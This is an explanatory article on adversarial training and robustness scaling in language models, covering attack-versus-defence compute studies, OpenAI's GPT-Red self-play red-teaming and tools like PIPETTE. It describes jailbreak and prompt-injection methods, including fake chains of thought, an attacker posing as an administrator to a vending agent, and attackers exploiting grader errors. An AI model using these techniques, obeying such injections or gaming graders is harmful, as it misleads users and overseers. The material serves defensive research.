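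Redwood Research judged the project more harshly a few months later, writing that it had fallen "well short" of its target. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass. Redwood Research also added a note to its original announcement, describing the announcement's tone as "overly positive".

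The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the attack, which would not help it recognise injuries elsewhere. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates might have made the old tricks useless and forced contractors to look for new ones. The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the classifier was too small even to fit the adversarial examples it trained on.

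### The same contest at many sizes

With human attackers, each measurement takes days of paid work. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used algorithms instead, and could therefore vary model size, attack compute and defence compute separately. It tested two families of open models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same data and have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters when turned into classifiers. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and the versions tested have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

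The six classification tasks were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and deciding which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training had to refuse harmful requests in their own words.

All three attacks insert a short string of tokens (words or fragments of words) into the text. The random-token attack tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. The gradient-guided attack uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, as projected gradient descent does for pixels. The beam-search attack extends several candidate strings at once and keeps the best, without using gradients. Here the attack success rate is the share of the model's correct labels that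 become wrong after the attack. Leaving out texts that the model already got wrong separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. On the refusal task, larger models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received.

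Attack compute had a much more regular effect. The researchers describe it with a straight line for the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b.$$

Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attack compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and attack. While success is rare, the relation is close to the power law $\rho\approx 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$. If $a$ were 0.5, for example, an attack that worked on 1% of texts would work on about 3% after a tenfold increase in compute. A low success rate at one level of compute therefore doesn't imply a low rate at a higher level.

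### Fewer examples, more compute

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia models of all sizes and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked 200 texts, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. Once the pool was large enough, they favoured recent attacks and those that caused the highest loss. They also strengthened the attack from 8 steps at the start of training to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding failures.

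On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on texts without an attack usually stayed the same or improved, whereas the image classifiers and the Go program had become worse at their ordinary tasks as they became more resistant to attack.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each example takes more compute to find and train on when the model is larger, so larger models still used more compute in total. Models that were more robust at the start kept their lead during training but did not increase it.

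### Attacks that the training left out

Howe and colleagues also ran held-out tests, with attacks that differed from those in training.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Did resistance carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided, up to 64 steps, string at the end | Same attack with 128 steps | Yes, at every size |
| Same | Beam search, string at the end | Yes, at every size |
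| Same | Gradient-guided, string nine tenths of the way through the text | Mostly in larger models, less in smaller ones |
| Same | Gradient-guided, string at the beginning | Not reliably at any size |
| Random tokens, string at the end | Gradient-guided, string at the end | Somewhat in small models, hardly in large ones |

The position tests are the most informative about generalisation, because a string of gibberish is just as irrelevant at the beginning of an email as at the end. Even the largest models evidently didn't learn a general rule to ignore such strings, much as the Go programs learned to handle some rings but not rings in general. Size did help with the smaller change of position, and Howe and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models might cope with larger changes too. That is plausible, but no model in the study came close to robustness with the string at the beginning,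 and the researchers ran that compute-intensive test only once per model.

The last row is an exception to the general pattern. After training on random strings, the gradient-guided attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% against small models, but changed little against larger ones. The researchers suspect that small models were so vulnerable that even a simple rule, such as discounting odd endings, helped them, whereas larger models already had that much resistance and needed training on stronger attacks to improve.

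### Why defence falls behind at a fixed size

To compare attack and defence, Howe and colleagues asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to

$$A=c\,D^{s},$$

where $A$ is the attack compute, $D$ is the defence compute, $c$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the compute an attacker needs, so the defence keeps pace. Below 1, it falls behind.

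With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, doubling the defence compute would multiply the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41. If the attacker also doubled its compute, its success rate would rise above 2%. The defender would need four times as much compute to offset a doubling by the attacker, and a hundred times as much to offset a tenfold increase.

The slope was below 1 at every model size tested, and even lower when the test attack differed from the training attack. For these classifiers, defence therefore does not keep pace with attack if the developer keeps the same model and only adds more of the same training.

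The developer uses the defence compute once per model, while the attack compute here is for a single text, so the slope doesn't measure which side uses more compute in total. An attacker with a 2% success rate must attack about fifty texts on average to get one success, using more compute on each. A defence can therefore be worth having even with a poor slope, if successful attacks come to require too much compute for the people likely to attempt them.

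Training that uses less compute could also change the slope. Howe and colleagues point to methods that look for failures by searching the model's internal representations instead of text, which use less compute than the gradient-guided attack. They did not test these methods, or adversarial training combined with other defences such as separate filters.

### How larger models could close the gap

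On Howe and colleagues' plot, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, which means that for a given amount of defence compute, an attacker needs more compute against a larger model. They conclude that if the trend continues, large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

This is compatible with a slope below 1 at every size, as a simple formula shows. Suppose that the attack compute needed also grows with the number of parameters $N$:

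$$A=k\,N^{b}D^{s}.$$

If the developer increases defence compute in proportion to model size, $A$ grows as $N^{b+s}$, and defence keeps pace whenever $b+s$ is at least 1. With the hypothetical slope of 0.5, $b$ would need to be at least 0.5. More adversarial training on the same model would still bring poor returns, but moving to larger models would make up for it. Howe and colleagues did not fit this formula, so it only illustrates how both of their findings can hold.

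Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured part of this trend by reanalysing their public data. The work is a preprint by a single author, who registered the analysis plan before examining the results. He took eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and asked how much defence compute each needed before a 128-step gradient-guided attack succeeded on no more than 10% of texts. Accuracy without an attack had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. For spam, the defence compute $B$ followed

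$$B(N)\propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs $10^{0.60}$, or about four times, the defence compute. Pretraining compute (the cost of training the original language model) grows in proportion to size in this family because every model learned from the same amount of text. So the tenfold larger model needs about four tenths of the share of pretraining compute that the smaller one needed. Over the whole range, the share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

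The exponent was below 1 on the other tasks too. The last column shows the extra defence compute that each estimate implies for a model ten times larger.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
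| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

Canale's registered test, which adjusted for the number of analyses, checked whether cost grows more slowly than model size. The estimate for word length was too uncertain to pass.

These figures are consistent with the finding that attackers outpace defenders, because Howe and colleagues kept the model fixed and increased both budgets, whereas Canale kept the number of attack steps fixed and increased the model's size. Each attack step has to run the model, so the same 128 steps take about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, while the defence against them takes only four times as much. The ratio of attack compute to defence compute therefore rises by a factor of about 2.5 in the defender's favour, which is the same kind of shift that Howe and colleagues saw on their plot.

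The two analyses also agree that larger models need fewer training examples but more compute for defence, as Howe and colleagues had found. The number of examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$, so a tenfold larger model needed about 38% as many. Compute per example grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so total compute should grow as about $N^{0.58}$, close to the measured $N^{0.60}$.

### How far to trust the exponent

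The estimate's main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. To keep compute similar across models, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. The attacks in training therefore grew stronger more slowly for the small models, which probably inflated the compute needed to defend them. If so, the true exponent is higher than 0.60. Canale checked the four smallest models, which shared one recipe, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the true exponent is above 0.60.

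The cost may also rise faster among the larger models, although the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for significance ($p=0.06$). If so, any extrapolation from these small classifiers to a frontier model would be too optimistic.

The result also depends on the attack used in training. After training with the random-token attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the gradient-guided attack. The lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. Since nobody reached the target, Canale could not estimate an exponent for this method at all. It would be wrong to conclude that the target is out of reach at any price, but nothing in these runs suggests that a larger model can compensate for a weak adversary. (He also ran a pilot with planted backdoors, where much depended on whether the defender knew the trigger.)

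### The cost of the cheapest attack

Each of these curves follows a single attack, but a real attacker can choose whichever attack needs the least compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much compute several attacks on generative language models used before obtaining harmful answers to half of the requests. A success rate after ten attempts would hide the difference between a model that produces a harmful answer on the first attempt and one that does so only on the tenth.

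Their attacks included a gradient-guided attack, a template attack that applied ready-made disguises such as role play, and an attack in which a second language model rewrote the request after each failure. The table compares Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Costs are in trillions of arithmetic operations, and success rates are the share of harmful requests that the model answered within ten attack steps.

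| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 7 billion parameters | Success rate, 0.5 billion | Success rate, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The gradient-guided attack took 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can use templates therefore gains little from the gradient-guided attack and loses little when it needs more compute. The larger model is about 15 times the size, so most of the 20-fold increase reflects the extra compute needed to run it. The totals also include a judge model that checks every answer and uses the same compute whatever the target's size, which makes the increases look smaller, especially for the template attack. The success rates don't have this problem, and they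 show the same contrast.

Adversarial training against one kind of attack can also leave a model more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning on adversarial requests written in ordinary language. The extra training cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% and that of the template attack from 86% to 83%. But the success rate of the gradient-guided attack, whose strings look nothing like ordinary language, rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this rise to the mismatch between those strings and the requests used in training. If they are right, a developer who tested only natural-sounding attacks would have reported an improvement without noticing that the model had become much more vulnerable to the gradient-guided attack.

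An attacker may also save compute by searching on a small model instead of the large target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and these strings worked on 15% of requests to a model with 8 billion. The success rate soon levelled off, so the method could not replace a direct attack, but it weakens the argument that larger models will be safe because every attack step on them takes a lot of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, so their measurements may understate the danger.

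### Spending compute on each answer

A defender can also use more compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* with OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and didn't adapt the models' reasoning to the form of the attack. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attempts tended towards zero. More reasoning did not help in some important cases, and OpenAI described the results as initial evidence.

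Longer reasoning could help against attacks that nobody anticipated, because it requires no examples of them. A model that reasons for longer may detect a conflict between an odd request and its instructions even if its training never covered that kind of request. But longer reasoning adds compute to every answer, including answers to the great majority of users who are not attacking anything, whereas adversarial training uses compute once per model.

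Later work shows that the benefit depends on what the attacker can see and do. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same improvement in smaller open models. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), the benefit also fades when attackers can use gradients or attack through images as well as text.

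*Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can then combine familiar parts correctly even if the whole input is new. This predicts that extra reasoning helps robust models more than fragile ones, and the paper's experiments support the prediction across several models and types of attack. On this account, even light adversarial training should make later reasoning more effective, so a developer can't simply replace that training with longer reasoning.

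### From classifiers to agents

The results apply most directly to classifiers that developers use to monitor other systems. A filter that screens an agent's messages or actions does the same job as the injury classifier, and an attacker who can fool it with little effort can get past it. How fast defence effort grows relative to attack effort also matters for an agent that reads web pages, since anyone can put text on a page.

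The classifier results are a poorer guide to whether an agent will pursue the intended goal. Redwood Research concluded after its own project that its injury classifier usually failed because it did not understand that a passage described an injury, a mistake that even a system pursuing the intended goal could make. A larger model would probably have done better, but the researchers would have learned little about goals from that. The catastrophes that worry them most require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. A system with that skill can avoid the catastrophe by not attempting it. This might be easier to learn than recognising every possible description of an injury, and if so, the classifier results give too pessimistic an estimate of agents' robustness.

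That argument assumes that training changes what the system aims at and not only what it does when it detects an attack. The team's suspicion about telltale signs casts doubt on this assumption. If a classifier can learn to treat texts that look like attacks more cautiously, a more capable system could do the same, and its good behaviour on the adversary's examples would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. Redwood Research expected this problem to persist in far more advanced systems unless the adversary's examples become indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

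None of the automated attacks on the classifiers meets that condition. A string of gibberish is easy to recognise and, like a small change to an image's pixels, never creates a distinguishing situation. The attack success rate against an agent with the wrong goal could therefore fall to zero without that goal changing.

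## GPT-Red: adversarial training at the scale of a frontier model

Most of the automated attacks on small classifiers were strings of gibberish. An agent that reads email, searches the web and edits files faces attackers who write plausible text, and if it obeys them it can leak data or spend money. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model that writes such text. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and describes GPT-Red's own training as the largest documented safety training run. The results mainly concern resistance to attack, but some come from kinds of work that the defence training left out, so they also bear on how far that resistance generalises.

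### Whose instructions count

Prompt injections can be direct, where a user tries to override the developer's rules through the chat, or indirect, where the injection is hidden in something the agent reads while it works. OpenAI trains its models to prioritise system and developer messages over user messages, and user messages over anything a tool returns. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, in which the user asks for harmful help that the model should refuse.

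An agent can't solve the problem of indirect injections by refusing, because the page with the attacker's text may also contain the information the user asked for. The agent has to use that information and ignore the attacker's text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an agenda for a youth sports camp. The agent searches the web for drills, and GPT-Red alters a result so that part of it resembles the agent's own reasoning, a type of attack OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. GPT-5.1 added an instruction for parents to wire their fees to the attacker's account. GPT-5.6 recognised the injection and ignored it.

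### One round of self-play

GPT-Red and its defenders train together, and a round goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as a single search result or email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that spot.
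3. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises. Often it also sees how probable each word of the defender's output was. It has a limited number of tries before it submits a final version.
4. Programs and judge models check the submission against the rules. An edited tool response may have to keep its proper format, for example. An invalid attack earns no reward.
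5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted and finished the user's task.
7. The learning algorithm updates both models.

Under the threat model, GPT-Red can alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but never the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. Without a validity check, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no outside attacker controls, and the defender would train on situations it will never encounter.

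An attacker can also win by exploiting the grader. In one direct-injection task, the developer's message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI found that its attackers commonly used such edge cases. A defender that trained on many of them would learn to accommodate the grader's mistakes. OpenAI improved the grading for its later tests to remove ambiguity.

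The rewards for the two sides are usually not mirror images of each other. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of the same problem in smaller models, write the defender's reward as

$$r_{\text{def}}=\Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1-\Phi_{\text{adv}}).$$

Here $\Phi_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ is defined the same way for the attacker's task. If the agent stops work at the first suspicious sentence, neither it nor the attacker gets any reward. If the defender were rewarded whenever the attacker failed, stopping work would be the easiest way to get reward.

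Researchers had already tried self-play between attackers and defenders on a smaller scale. OpenAI lists *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) among the most similar work. The paper introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which an attacker tries to steer conversations towards help that the defender should refuse. GPT-Red's training includes tasks of this kind but adds agents with tools and a much wider range of environments and goals.

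### What made the attacker and the defender stronger

OpenAI scaled up the attacker's search during each attack, the training compute, and the variety of environments. Its experiments give separate evidence for the first two.

To study search, the researchers used an attacker with no special training, an internal model that doesn't refuse requests. One version wrote many independent attacks, and another wrote them one after another and could learn from each response. For both, the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which at least one attack worked, rose with the number of queries. The sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, most clearly when it had many. Training helps an attacker use its queries better. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries. It learned to write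 programs that test many variants at once, and in one case it narrowed down a secret number by elimination.

The test of self-play used direct injections and a fairly small defender. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and a model that trained alongside the defender (self-play). The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust on a held-out test. This is good evidence that a stronger adversary can produce a stronger defence, not just a longer list of attacks. Howe and colleagues compared attack compute with defence compute for small classifiers, but OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to do the same here, so the result doesn't show whether defence keeps pace with attack.

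The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found a new one. The attacker used simple demands to ignore previous instructions early in training and fake chains of thought only later, so the contest produced its own curriculum. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests they had not forgotten older strategies.

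For variety, OpenAI added an attacker to the tasks on which it normally trains its models. GPT-Red could tamper with search results, emails, calendar entries, code repositories and the output of developers' own functions. It could also make images, such as a scanned document containing an instruction. Some environments imitated the work of ChatGPT Atlas, the browser agent that OpenAI had been hardening with automated attacks since 2025. In these environments, the attacker controlled only a small part of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment.

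No published experiment varies the number of environments while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Such an experiment would be useful because, in the maze experiments, longer training was a poor substitute for levels that contained something new to the agent.

The population of defenders also mattered. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also tended to do this, and did worse against other models. To see whether several defenders would help, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

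The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of models up to and including GPT-5.5, in all the environments. It used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then tested it in a copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition, whose scenarios and goals differed from those in training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

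Some of that gap comes from the chance to rehearse. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender first. OpenAI also warns that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. Still, GPT-Red did succeed outside the laboratory, against a vending machine agent in OpenAI's office. After rehearsing in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, sell a new item worth over $100 for the same amount and cancel another customer's order.

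### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It then ran several tests, which differ in what was held back from training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | The competition scenarios | 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol |
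| Strong attacks and unfamiliar domains | The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all of agentic coding | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| Human attacks from the competition | The attacks and scenarios | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after a correction for one grading error |

OpenAI reports that Sol had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest benchmark for direct injections as its best production model from four months earlier, which OpenAI does not name. Resistance to fake chains of thought rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

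The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reported that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in a passage added in August, defines the measure as successful attacks divided by queries to the defender. The 3.8% therefore covers everything GPT-Red tried in the indirect scenarios, not just the stronger attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

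An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than the rate per attempt suggests. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts. At 0.05%, it would take nearly 1,400. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios may be easy to break and others nearly impossible, so the actual numbers would differ. The 3.77% should not be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84% success against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded, not the share of attempts. OpenAI ran the indirect test without the additional safeguards that protect its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

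The lower scores on the strong attacks are the most informative about generalisation. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left agentic coding out of the defence training. Resistance improved on all these sets, which is more than the Go programs or the small classifiers achieved after comparable changes to the attack. But resistance remained incomplete. Grading errors account for some of the remaining failures, and the published results don't show how many.

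The gains in resistance did not extend to jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. OpenAI found that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 against them. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and long conversations than on injections, so the cause may be a lack of coverage rather than a limit of the method. OpenAI treats the jailbreak results as provisional, but they suggest that Sol learned to resist the attacks it saw in training and similar ones, without becoming harder to manipulate in general.

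It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI has not published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it, and successive models differ in many other ways. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to training since GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The small self-play experiment is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of released models, though it covers far less.

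### Testing with an attacker that adapts

Fixed sets of attacks soon stop being useful. On OpenAI's set of known injections through connected services such as email, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks, while GPT-5.5 and Sol both resisted 100%. On a harder set for web search and function calls, GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3%, Sol 91.0%, Terra 94.6% and Luna 89.7%. Of the last three, Luna did worst on these known attacks but best against GPT-Red's indirect ones. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to treat any one score as a measure of general robustness.

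Defences that have faced only fixed attacks often fail once an attacker adapts to them, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). *AutoPI* (2026) cites a test of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

GPT-Red can revise each attack in response to what GPT-5.6 does. But its own training ended before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, and the published results don't include an attacker retrained against the finished model. In Go, defended programs also resisted the adversaries they had trained against, but then lost to new ones. The equivalent test here would be training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6. The first results might be much worse than 3.77%, and the compute GPT-Red needed to find new attacks would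 show how much protection the defence provides.

Robustness may also depend on how much a model reasons. The paper's tests ran all the models at roughly a high reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, reports safety tests at the lowest setting, where the updated Sol still resisted all the known attacks through connected services. However, earlier models already resisted nearly all of those attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how Sol would do against GPT-Red with less reasoning.

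OpenAI measured all these figures itself, and TechRepublic notes that independent tests are still needed to show how well they carry over to other applications. The same caveat applies to OpenAI's claim that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to prompt injections than Sol.

### More attacks, and a weaker defence

To test whether a red-teaming tool that finds more successful attacks also produces a better defence, He and colleagues compared two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write injections and rewards it when they work. The researchers ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

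The team then trained Qwen3-4B on each collection with reinforcement learning, using the reward $r_{\text{def}}$, and tested the resulting agents on 40 pairs from a different benchmark against three kinds of hijacking attack not used in training. One inserted prepared text that imitates chat formatting. The other two searched for a working injection, with about 250 attempts per pair. The worst-case hijacking rate, the highest of the three success rates, was 47.5% after training on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

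The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-8B, another small model, and with imitation instead of reinforcement learning. In imitation, the agent learns to copy the actions it would have taken without an attack. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the most successful attack hijacked. The last column gives the results for a new tool by the same team.

| Model | Training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
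|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only one difference is large. The other two amount to one or two pairs and could easily be chance. The test was also deliberately hard. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team chose pairs that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results show that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they are too few to show that it usually makes the defence worse.

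### Counting strategies instead of attacks

He and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of variety in the attacks. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing that strategy on other tasks. The defender may then learn to recognise only a few tricks from thousands of successful injections. The Go adversaries similarly kept building the same shape inside the ring.

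Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer can reward injections that differ in their words or in their text embeddings. Its attacker learned to earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. PISmith encourages less predictable wording, but does so less once the attacker succeeds often enough. *AutoPI* makes the same distinction between a high success rate and coverage, which is how many distinct ways of building an injection work.

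PIPETTE tries to measure strategies directly. For every successful injection, a language model describes how the text diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions:

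$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\,\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\,\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}.$$

The columns of $X$ are the descriptions, the columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term is the reproduction error. The second penalises descriptions that draw on many strategies, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

When a new injection succeeds, a grader model rates how completely the known strategies explain it, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. With $ES$ for this score, the attacker's extra reward is

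$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi_{\text{adv}}\,(1-ES).$$

A reworded old trick might score 0.9 and receive a reward of 0.1, while a new trick that scores 0.2 would receive 0.8. A failed injection receives no reward, however original it is. The program regularly updates the set of strategies and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to a trick it had dropped.

The researchers used the same score to test their explanation, measuring how well the strategies each tool had found so far explained attacks from outside its training. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages, while PIPETTE's kept rising and reached about 0.60. This supports the view that the older tools had stopped finding new strategies while their collections continued to grow.

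However, the experiment does not separate the variety of attacks from their number. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and the researchers acknowledge that the tools sampled attacks differently. A cleaner test would be to train defenders on equally large collections with different numbers of strategies. Help Net Security also points out that the team has not checked the grader's ratings against human judgment. Variety is still the most plausible explanation, partly because OpenAI's attackers fell into the same repetition when they trained against one defender or against defenders that did not learn. RL-Hammer and PISmith both trained against a single frozen model.

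As a remedy, OpenAI relies on many defenders with different weaknesses, while He and colleagues explicitly reward new strategies. The two approaches could be combined, but nobody can yet compare them, because OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's attacks looked diverse on inspection but gives no count of distinct strategies.

### Resisting attacks without abandoning the task

The imitation-trained agents in the table were hard to hijack partly because they had become less useful. An agent that gives up easily on users' tasks will also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Without any attack, the original Llama-8B completed 40.2% of the users' tasks, but after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks it completed only 15.5%.

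A single reward for a whole task gives the agent little guidance here, because it doesn't show which step went wrong. The second half of PIPETTE therefore also rewards individual tokens $y$:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid H',z^{+})}{\pi_\theta(y\mid H',z^{-})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probability for a token, and $H'$ is everything the agent has read and written so far, including the injection. The message $z^{+}$ instructs the model to ignore the injection, and $z^{-}$ instructs it to obey. A token that is more likely under $z^{+}$ than under $z^{-}$ earns a positive reward. The developers can write these messages because they planted the injection and know where it is, but the agent doesn't receive them in deployment.

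Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%, after this training and a further reward for checking that each planned action serves the user's request. On the 40 hard pairs, the stronger of the two searching attacks had hijacked an undefended 20-billion-parameter model in 92.5% of cases. After the full PIPETTE training, the same attack succeeded in 10%. The attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and the researchers say an attacker with a larger budget may succeed more often.

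OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general capabilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. If so, GPT-5.6 avoided the loss of ordinary performance seen in image classifiers and Go programs.

### Behaviour when nobody is attacking

Suppose an agent has learned to finish its assigned task by any available means, while the user wants it finished only by means she has authorised. When an attacker tries to divert the agent, an agent with either goal would usually ignore the attacker and carry on, so the reward $r_{\text{def}}$ would be 1 in both cases. Most injection tests therefore do not distinguish between these two goals.

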